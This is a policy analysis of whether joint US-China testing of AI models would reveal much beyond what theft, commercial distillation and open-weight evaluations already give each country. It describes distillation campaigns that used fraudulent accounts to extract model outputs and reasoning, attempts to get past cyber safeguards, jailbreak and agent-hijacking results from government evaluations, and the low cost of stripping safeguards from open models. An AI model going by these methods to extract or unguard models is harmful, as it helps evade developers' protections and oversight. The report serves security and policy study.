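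The chip specifications are harder to exploit. A rival that understood a TPU perfectly would still need a factory that could make it. Software written for Google's chips would need extensive rewriting to run on anyone else's, and design documents tend to omit what their writers take for granted. Ding could have filled some of these gaps for the GPU systems, which he worked on, but probably fewer for the TPUs. The files also describe machines as they stood in 2022 and 2023, and exact specifications go out of date faster than general ways of organising a cluster.

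None of the seven categories covers model weights, training data or the results of model tests. Someone who had read all 14,000 pages of Ding's files could explain how Google connects its chips but would not know whether its next model could break into a power company's network. A government tester learns what a model can do but, as in the British and American tests, very little about the machines used to train and run it.

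Only one form of joint testing, a visit to a data centre, would overlap substantially with the theft, because inspectors would see the machines and some of the wiring. If Chinese officials had Ding's files, a visit would partly repeat what they knew. But it could also show them which parts of the old designs Google had kept, so the theft might make even this kind of test more valuable to them.

### Does theft make a joint test cheap?

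Theft reduces what a rival would newly learn from a joint test only where the stolen material supplies the same information. Ding's files contain almost none of what testers learn by querying a model, so the theft barely changes how much such a test would reveal. The case is mainly a reason for Google to improve its security, and gives little reason to worry less about joint testing.

The argument is stronger if it treats the case as evidence of what insiders can reach rather than of what China already has. An employee who can keep taking chip specifications for a year might also take model weights or an internal report on an unreleased model. A rival with a source like that would learn, without needing permission, more than any joint test was likely to show it.

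Stolen documents can also be more reliable than a test. Google wrote these files for its own engineers, who needed them to be accurate, whereas a developer that knows a rival is testing its model can submit a weakened one. The victim of a theft may not know what it has lost. Google was unaware of the main uploads for nineteen months. In a joint test on its own servers, it could have logged every prompt and reply and known the same day what the other side had seen. A company that knows what it has lost can respond, for instance by changing a design or retiring a compromised test.

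Still, theft is a poor substitute for a test when a government needs a particular question answered by a particular date. Ding copied files for almost a year, and more than six months then passed before he pitched his company in Beijing. The delay was partly due to his own pace, and a well-placed employee could copy a single test report in minutes. But the rival would need that employee on the right team just before the relevant launch, which it can't arrange at short notice.

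An insider also takes what he can reach and has a use for. Ding wanted to sell software for managing clusters of chips, so he took files about clusters of chips. Chhabria's August ruling used the words "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* applies to the theft itself. At the sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The two descriptions are consistent if the copying was systematic but the plan for using the copies was not. An intelligence service that depended on sources like Ding would receive much material on some subjects and none on others, and it could not question the model further to clear up a doubtful point.

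Theft is risky for the thief, but it is less clear how much risk it carries for a government that benefits. Ding faced up to ten years on each theft count and received less than one year in total. On 19 October, nearly four years after Ding first met investors in China, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus. Beijing called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified measures in response. Trump and Xi still met in Shenzhen a month later.

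What China gained is unknown. The State Department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" the theft, which does not commit the department to saying that anyone benefited. China's commerce ministry denied that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen trade secrets. Even an impressive new Chinese cluster would not show that the theft helped, because its engineers could have found the same solutions themselves or read about them elsewhere. The baseline rises only by what somebody in China has read, understood and used, and the number of stolen pages is a poor measure of that. In this case, the gain could be anything from nothing to a useful head start.

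### Recruitment

A joint test could also make later thefts easier by introducing people who know secrets to people who want them. Ding's case shows how little introduction is needed. A Rongshu executive offered him a job by email, at a good salary. The indictment does not accuse Rongshu of asking for Google's files, and Ding had begun copying them before the first email it lists. Chinese companies can make such offers to engineers all over Silicon Valley without any agreement between governments, so joint testing would barely increase the exposure of ordinary AI engineers, who would not take part in it.

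Government testers would attend joint testing sessions, and they are a different kind of target. There are few of them, some know private test questions or classified thresholds, and a foreign intelligence service may not know who they are. Unlike paid access to a model, a series of meetings would give that service their names and faces and, after enough social contact, some idea of who was short of money or unhappy in the job.

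The danger depends on how much the two teams have to talk. They can query a model over a network with hardly any personal contact. Exchanging test methods in detail requires long conversations between specialists, and a site visit adds the company's own engineers to the people a recruiter could meet. Governments could send liaison officers who have never seen the private questions, require at least two people at every meeting, and make staff report any private approach. These precautions would help, but an officer who doesn't know the questions can't explain a disputed result.

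American intelligence officers would presumably take an interest in the Chinese testers too, so Beijing may be just as nervous about the dinners. But in RAND's account, such contacts helped make nuclear safety cooperation with the Soviet Union work, so a government that cut them to the minimum would reduce the risk but also lose some of that benefit.

### How far one case can be generalised

On paper, Google's security in 2022 and 2023 was good. The company had guards, cameras and badge readers, and staff needed two-factor authentication for their work accounts. Automated tools and human analysts looked for suspicious activity, such as an employee logging in from one place while his badge opened a door in another. Google restricted network access for staff travelling in China, and limited sensitive files to people whose work required them. Prosecutors had a reason to present these measures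 favourably, because information only counts as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. Ding evaded the controls by copying material into a notes application and having a colleague scan his badge at the office while he was in China.

Google had the data to catch him, since its records contained evidence of the earlier uploads, which investigators found once they searched. This suggests that Google's weakness was in deciding when to search. An AI company could correct that fairly cheaply by searching an employee's full history after the first suspicious transfer, and Google may have done so since. A smaller developer would have less money for security than Google but also fewer people to watch, so the case is not a clear guide to the risk at laboratories such as OpenAI or Anthropic. It also does not show how well any company protects model weights, which are much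 larger than a set of PDFs and may be guarded separately.

The defence argued that a wide range of employees and contractors could open many of the files. If so, that weakened Google's claim that the files were secret, but it also means that many other people could have taken them. The jury rejected the argument as a defence to the charges, though such wide access at a large technology company would still be worrying.

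Prosecutions also give a skewed sample of theft, because they include only people who were caught. Google discovered the full extent of Ding's copying after he had promoted his company on stage, which a trained agent would have avoided doing. More careful thieves may therefore have obtained far more than Ding did, but there is no sound way to estimate how much from a single conviction.

Outcomes vary widely in other recent cases, none of which concerns AI. The engineer Gong Chenguang received 46 months, about four times Ding's sentence, for stealing trade secrets on the detection of nuclear missiles, according to California Insider's *Ex-Google Engineer Convicted of Stealing AI Infrastructure Secrets for Chinese Ventures*. In July 2026 the Justice Department dropped its economic espionage charges against Pangang, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries after 15 years, according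 to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*. Prosecutors did not convict Pangang even though it belonged to the Chinese state, a connection they struggled to establish in Ding's case. Court records can therefore understate a government's part in a theft, and early press coverage can overstate it.

A rival government may not need to recruit the thief. The United States first used the law behind the sanctions on Zhisuan in February 2026, against a Russian national, his company and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates, over trade secrets stolen from an American firm. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) identifies them as brokers. If brokers begin to deal in AI secrets, a state could buy material from an insider it has never met, and theft would depend less on having the right person in the right team.

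American court records cover only theft from American companies. If the United States has sources inside Chinese AI developers, it has strong reason to keep them out of court, and their reports would be part of the American baseline. Outsiders therefore have some evidence of how much theft might reduce what China would newly learn from a joint test, but almost none of how much it might reduce what the United States would newly learn.

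## Commercial access: the distillation campaigns against American models

Unlike a reader of Ding's stolen files, a paying customer can learn a great deal about what a model can do but very little about how its developer built it. For a closed model, commercial access therefore overlaps more than any other source with query access in a joint test.

### What a paying customer can learn

A customer can ask a model anything its safeguards allow, as often as the customer is willing to pay. A government with an account could put its own test questions to the model and score the answers. It could connect the model to software tools and repeat the kind of agent test that the American and British institutes ran in 2024. It would also learn what the model costs, how fast it works and which requests it refuses.

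A customer can also use a model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The industry calls copying a model's abilities without permission "adversarial distillation". The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that the copy may lack the original's safety measures.

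In the simplest version, a developer writes many prompts, x, and collects an answer, y, to each from the stronger "teacher" model. It then adjusts the weights, θ, of its own "student" model to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(y | x)

Here p_θ(y | x) is the probability that the student gives the teacher's answer y to prompt x, and the sum covers every pair collected. As L falls, the student becomes more likely to reproduce the teacher's answers. The developer doesn't need the teacher's weights, but the student learns only from the answers collected, so a narrow set of prompts gives it only a narrow range of the teacher's abilities.

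Chinese researchers have openly described doing this. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had them translated and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages. The team used these to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

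The teacher can also mark the student's attempts at problems against a list of criteria, and training then rewards the student for high marks. The teacher can write the practice problems too. Text that shows the teacher's reasoning is especially useful in training because the student can learn the intermediate steps as well as the result.

### The accusations of 2026

According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that staff at the Chinese developer DeepSeek had evaded its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. On 23 February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (presumably each a request and its reply) with its model Claude. The firms mostly wanted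 Claude's skill at coding, using software tools and working through long tasks.

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal departments a memorandum, NSTM-4. He wrote that foreign entities, mainly in China, were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American models, according to Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*. The Next Web reported that the government would share intelligence about the campaigns with American developers and look for ways to hold the perpetrators to account.

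Kratsios also conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). If a distilled model falls short of its teacher by an unknown amount, a Chinese official cannot test Qwen to find out what Claude can do.

By June, Anthropic was also accusing operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). The most detailed government account came on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued advisory AA26-251A. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) had extracted billions of tokens, fragments of words that models read and write,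 in millions of exchanges since late 2024. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*.

Two days later Anthropic published much larger numbers. The table compares its February counts with the September ones, which come from Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

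| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Named among at least seven firms |

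The September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges, but some of these may have had little to do with training. Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of passing their own customers' requests to Claude and presenting the replies as their own models' output. Moonshot forwarded about 300,000 requests this way in ten days. A company that does this may keep the replies for training, or it may just be temporarily short of computing power.

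### How far to believe them

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusation "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. After the September advisory, China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies. It added that distillation is common practice everywhere, including in the United States, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot has attributed the performance of its Kimi K3 model to original changes to its design.

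Chinese officials have been less absolute in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, The Straits Times reported, they defended distillation as a standard technique but told American officials they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not illegal in itself, and much of the American complaint concerns companies' terms of use.

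The accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic competes with these firms, and Kimi K3 has been winning American users with its lower price. Anthropic also campaigns for restrictions on chip exports, and it used its February disclosure to argue that the firms' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models and therefore does not show that the restrictions have failed. It published counts and descriptions of the traffic but not the account records behind them. American developers also face lawsuits from writers, artists and publishers who say the developers trained models on their work without permission, which helps explain why Beijing speaks of "double standards".

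Politics may have influenced the timing. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Kratsios issued his memorandum a few weeks before Trump's planned visit to Beijing. The September advisory came shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. On the day of the advisory, Bessent told an audience in Dallas that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". A government that wants to defend its chip policy and reassure the public about the American lead has reason to attribute Chinese progress to copying.

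The evidence for large-scale querying is fairly good. Anthropic said that other companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms, and Reuters found Chinese documents that describe similar methods, though on a much smaller scale. The effect on Chinese models is less certain. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason China had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

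The campaigns also don't show what the Chinese government itself has learned. The agencies wrote that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that awareness is a much weaker claim than direction. A reply from Claude in Alibaba's training data immediately adds to the baseline of Chinese companies, but it adds to that of a Chinese intelligence service only if the service asks for it.

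### A joint test beside the campaigns

Suppose Chinese officials run an American model through 5,000 tasks ten times each, for a total of 50,000 runs. If each run counts as one exchange, the test would equal 0.3% of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February disclosure and about 0.03% of the September total. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba's campaign peaked at almost three million exchanges a day, a rate that would match the test in under half an hour.

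The test looks much larger when measured in tokens. If each run is a long agent task of 20,000 tokens, the total is 1 billion tokens, which is no longer negligible compared with the "billions" in the advisory.

But "billions" is vague and probably an understatement. If Anthropic's 190 million exchanges averaged 500 tokens each, they contained 95 billion tokens, and the joint test would come to about 1% of that. The 500 is a guess, and requests that make a model write out its reasoning probably produce longer replies, which would make the test's share smaller.

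The first calculation is also weak because it counts each agent run as one exchange, although a run consists of many messages. At 40 messages per run, the test would involve 2 million exchanges, which is 12.5% of the February total rather than 0.3%, and again about 1% of the September total. Anyone who quotes the 0.3% figure should therefore say what counts as an exchange.

If the testers keep the transcripts, the token count is a better guide than the number of tasks to what they could use for training. If they keep only the scores, they cannot distil the model, however many tokens it produced. The number and choice of tasks then matter most, because they determine how much the scores reveal about the model's abilities.

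Either count limits the owner's exposure only if the model runs on the owner's computers. Testers who ran it on their own computers would hold the weights and could produce as many transcripts as they liked.

Reasoning text can matter more than either count. In an agent test, the model's actions also show how it breaks up a problem, even if the owner hides the reasoning. But part of each transcript is output from the testers' own software, which carries no new information about the model.

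Small sets of answers can also be useful, as the Shanghai researchers evidently thought when they collected 5,000. A developer with no other access to a model might learn a good deal from 50,000 transcripts, but one that already has millions of exchanges with that model would gain very little from 50,000 more, unless they covered something the developer had been unable to reach.

Transcripts from a joint test could be more valuable if the test took place before a model's launch. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Pre-launch transcripts would give a company like MiniMax a head start of a few weeks, though on a small scale, and it could collect far more on launch day if its accounts still worked.

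The simplest protection is to let the testers read transcripts at a secure site and take away only the scores and a few agreed examples. This would make disputed scores harder to resolve.

The owner could also gain training material from the test. According to Anthropic, some distillers used Claude to produce tens of thousands of practice problems for their own models. Five thousand well-made test tasks with automatic marking are the same kind of material, so by this measure a joint test is sizeable.

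### What an account cannot provide

An ordinary account gives no pre-release access and reveals least about the abilities that worry governments most. According to Infobae, Zhipu tried to extract the cyber skills of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model on general sale, but found its defences harder to break than expected and turned to an older model, Opus 4.6. The September advisory does list Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot distilled. But a distiller that wants help with ordinary coding can avoid the strongest safeguards, while a government that wants to measure a model's ability to attack computer networks will encounter them unless it can test a version without them.

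Some American companies do not sell their models to Chinese customers at all. Anthropic, citing national security, does not sell Claude in China or to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. People have evidently got around this rule with unauthorised accounts, but these are a poor basis for an official assessment. Anthropic may close an account halfway through a set of tests, and a Chinese official could hardly raise the results with American counterparts without explaining how China had obtained them.

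The replies may also be unreliable. The September advisory recommends that developers subtly alter their models' replies to suspected distillers without telling them. The Next Web objects that innocent customers could receive worse answers without knowing it. The same would happen to a foreign government that used an unauthorised account to measure a model. If the model failed a task, the testers could not tell whether it lacked the ability or the developer had tampered with the reply.

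An official test would not remove this doubt, because the owner could submit a weakened model. The two governments could at least agree to let the testers repeat some tasks on the public version after launch. If the results were much better, the testers could ask the owner why, which someone with an unauthorised account cannot do. A large improvement that the owner could not explain would suggest that the tested model had been weakened.

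### A shrinking baseline

American developers have been closing these routes for some time. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies majority-owned by Chinese firms, wherever they are based. By February 2026 it had tightened identity checks on the account types that distillers most often abused, built systems to recognise their traffic and begun sharing technical evidence with other developers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic restricted customers' ability to edit conversation history, which had helped distillers extract reasoning. The suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June also applied to Chinese customers.

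Washington has so far relied more on warnings and support for developers than on penalties. In April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would create a public list of firms that extract American models and would authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Bessent wrote in July that sanctions and the Entity List, which restricts exports to named companies, would be "on the table". By mid-October the government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation.

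The Commerce Department's new chip rule, in force since 19 November, limits distillation less directly. It requires licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power that Chinese companies use in data centres abroad. The rule doesn't stop them from sending questions to Claude if they can get an account, but they will have fewer chips to train a model on the answers.

These measures seem to be having some effect. Z.AI planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date, partly because safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times on 26 November. Another source said that the safeguards had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead. The sources are anonymous,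 and delays in a project of this size can have many causes. But if the safeguards did slow these companies, distillation must have been contributing something to their work.

The formula for marginal intelligence value implies that each closed account could make a joint test more revealing to China, because the test would repeat less of what China can already learn through commercial access. How much more depends on what China wants from the test. A joint test would do little for a distillation campaign that has lost access to tens of millions of exchanges, because 50,000 transcripts cannot replace them.

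A government needs far fewer exchanges to measure a model than to copy it. Anthropic recognises distillation largely by its volume and repetition, and a few thousand varied test questions have neither. So the crackdown has probably reduced China's ability to copy American models more than its ability to assess them. As long as that remains true, a joint test of a model already on sale would add little to what China could learn on its own about the model's ordinary abilities. The same test would add much more if developers verified every customer's identity thoroughly enough to keep Chinese testers out.

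The United States may also lose some intelligence of its own because of the crackdown. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic could also see Alibaba's research on model design because Alibaba used Claude for it. Some of the traffic in the September report contained sensitive information from individuals, multinational companies and people linked to governments, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026).

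An American company could thus see which skills its Chinese rivals wanted in their next models, sometimes before those models appeared. A joint test would measure how well the finished models perform, which the company could not see. As Chinese developers lose access to Claude or move to other suppliers, Anthropic will learn less about the skills they want.

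## Open weights and published papers: American evaluations of Chinese models

The United States can download most of the leading Chinese models for free, while China has to buy or steal much of what it learns about closed American ones. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish their models' weights on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, usually with a paper on how they built them. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, which it has done since September 2025.

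### How CAISI tests a Chinese model

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the procedure in the most detail. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran the model on its own cloud servers. It sent no queries to Z.ai or any other company hosting the model, so nobody in China saw the questions.

To run Z.ai's model well, CAISI used the compressed version of the weights that Z.ai seemed to offer its own customers and followed Z.ai's recommended settings. It checked the set-up by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For mathematics, it also used a prompt that Z.ai had posted alongside the model. Without the prompt, the math scores were 5–10% lower. A joint test might pass on this kind of knowledge about how to get the best performance from a model, but Z.ai had already published it.

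In its first evaluation, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task.

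Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking followed in November 2025, and CAISI judged it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Both solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. CAISI also found that Kimi's answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points when it was questioned in Chinese and 7% in English. A Chinese testing body would be unlikely to share that result in an exchange.

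These findings go out of date quickly. By July 2026, none of the public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 had worked. The model also refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused to develop a working attack when the request was presented as an ordinary technical task.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and the eight months

The most quoted number comes from the evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, which found that the model trailed the American frontier by about eight months (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own results had put it level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then about two months old, but on CAISI's tests it performed more like GPT-5, from August 2025. The table shows the share of tasks solved in six of CAISI's nine benchmarks.

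| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics competition (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Fixing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Translating software between languages (PortBench, not public) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
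| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

DeepSeek V4 Pro is level with the best American model in mathematics and far behind it in hacking. To get one number out of results like these, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, item response theory, in which the probability that model i solves task j is

p_ij = σ(θ_i − δ_j)

Here θ_i is the model's ability, δ_j is the difficulty of the task, and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI estimated every θ and δ together from all the results, giving the five subject areas equal weight. It then looked up when an American model had first reached the Chinese model's ability.

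DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time. This is an average over very different subjects, so an official worried about cyberattacks would learn more from the last row of the table than from the eight-month figure.

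### Why other estimates are shorter

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the average lag of open models at four months in May 2026. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated a lag of four to seven months in cyber abilities.

| Estimate | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | About 8 months |
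| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open and best closed models, general index | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, all subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, cyber only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber, but did not state the lags in months. The lags in the table are the times between the models' release dates.

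The two governments get nearly the same results when they test the same model on the same subject. UK AISI also matched GLM-5.2 to Opus 4.6 on its 70 short cyber tasks, a gap of four months. The seven-month gap comes from a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. UK AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations. It also did little to tune its methods to the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

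Epoch's figure is harder to reconcile with CAISI's. Epoch compares open and closed models from any country and averages over several months, while CAISI's eight-month figure is for one Chinese model at its release. The choice of tests probably matters more. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared public and private benchmarks and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If so, much the same models could trail by four months on mostly public tests and eight on a set that includes private ones. A developer can also choose which public results to advertise, whereas CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw any results. But the use of private tests cannot fully explain CAISI's larger gap, because CAISI built its hacking challenges from a public collection and DeepSeek V4 Pro still did badly on them.

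Even the length of the Chinese lag is uncertain. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index, between GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) and Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The lag is eight months if measured from GPT-5 and five if measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's margin of error for Kimi runs from 148 to 159, which includes both American models' scores.

Evaluators also disagree about whether the gap is growing. UK AISI found that the cyber gap, which was six to ten months through most of 2025, had since shrunk. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap had widened slightly since October. CAISI's chart also shows it widening, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compared the chart with an index from Artificial Analysis, a private testing company, on which the gap has stayed about the same. The Decoder suspects CAISI of having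 a political agenda, which is a fair worry because the agency's first DeepSeek report came out with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". But CAISI published its scores and method, and its cyber result for GLM-5.2 was no more favorable to American models than the British one.

By November, estimates of China's lag had diverged again. In a joint investigation, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China rejected the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld five months earlier. A week later, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months.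 Chinese models could well be close behind in hacking, which Zhipu trained for specifically, and further behind in general.

The lag matters for joint testing because American officials can use it to predict roughly what a new Chinese model can do. If the model resembles an American one from four months ago, the government has already seen those abilities and had four months to prepare for them. A joint test would then mostly confirm what American testers could have predicted. This holds only while the American lead lasts, and not for any ability that a Chinese developer reaches first.

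### What Chinese papers disclose

Testers can use a model's weights to find out what it can do, and technical papers help explain how its developer achieved it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies the model, is fairly typical. It gives the model's internal dimensions, its type of attention (the mechanism that relates each word to the others), and the number format of its weights. The model contains 896 "experts", smaller networks that specialise during training, and selects 16 of them for each token, plus two that it always uses. Using so few at a time saves a great deal of computing power. A competent engineer could learn much of this from the weights, but reading the description takes less work.

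The papers also cover training methods. DeepSeek's paper on R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, described how the company rewarded the model for solving mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. Other developers soon used similar methods.

The papers disclose much less about data. Nvidia's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a page for customers who run that model on Nvidia's service, lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". Evaluators need this information to judge how much of a Chinese model's abilities come from answers copied from Claude or GPT.

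Outsiders can still estimate the computing power behind a training run with a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

According to DeepSeek's December 2024 paper on V3, the model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Epoch lists several later Chinese models at between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴. Its estimate for GPT-5 is about ten times higher, but it labels that estimate "speculative", and it has no figure for most closed American models of 2026.

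### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek's V3 paper also reported that training had taken 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, that came to $5.576 million, a figure that has been widely misunderstood.

The figure is believable. Dividing the 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations by the reported hours gives about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, roughly a third of the H800's rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s could have finished the work in under two months.

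But the paper stated that the sum covered only the final training run and left out earlier research and experiments with the design and data. The sum also excluded salaries and the purchase of the chips. Many commentators nevertheless took it as the price of building a leading AI model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He runs a competitor and was arguing for export controls, but his comparison is closer because it is between two training runs. On his figures DeepSeek's run was several times cheaper, which is impressive but far less than the thousandfold difference suggested by the comparison with data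 centres.

DeepSeek had published an accurate number along with the information needed to interpret it, and many readers still drew the wrong conclusion. Readers could have made the same mistake in September 2025, when DeepSeek gave the cost of turning V3 into R1 as $294,000, which again left out most of the work behind R1.

The $5.6 million figure would do little to help an American official estimate how much money and how many chips China needs to build a frontier model. A joint test would help even less, because the model's answers don't show how many failed experiments came before it. The official would need accounts, purchase records or a frank engineer, and most proposals for joint testing include none of these.

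### What American developers publish

American developers used to disclose more about how they built their models. OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020 gave the model's size, 175 billion parameters, and the sources of its training text. Its GPT-4 report of March 2023 withheld the size, hardware, computing power, data and training method, citing competition and safety as reasons. Other leading American developers have mostly followed. OpenAI also began hiding its models' full reasoning with o1 in 2024, partly to protect a competitive advantage.

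The companies do publish system cards, which accompany new models and cover their behaviour, safeguards and results on tests for dangerous abilities. Some run to well over a hundred pages and describe embarrassing failures. But companies do not always publish them on time, or at all. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after people could use the model, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, saying it was not a frontier model.

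Chinese developers have tended to publish more about how their models are built than about the models' dangers. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2's weights but reported no results of its own for cyber abilities, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. American readers therefore have to test Chinese models for dangers themselves, while Chinese readers can learn quite a lot about the dangers of an American model but very little about its construction. This may be changing, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published scores on two cyber benchmarks for its next model, GLM-5.3.

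The American government has also published test results for American models, which China can read. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 included, for comparison, scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with their outer safeguards switched off. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known flaw in Chrome's software into a working attack, Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the available points and GLM-5.2 captured 21.4%. A joint test that gave Chinese officials only a score like this would have repeated what CAISI had already posted on its website. They would still lack the transcripts, which show how the model developed the attack.

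### An uneven exchange

After a model's launch, a joint test would mainly add a view of how the model behaves without its safeguards. American testers who hold a Chinese model's weights can see this without China's permission. The House committees estimate that stripping the safeguards from a Chinese open model costs a few thousand dollars in computing power. Nothing prevents CAISI from testing stripped versions, though it has not published results for any.

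China cannot download and test closed American models the way the United States can with Chinese models whose weights are open. It would therefore probably gain much more than the United States if they exchanged one released model each.

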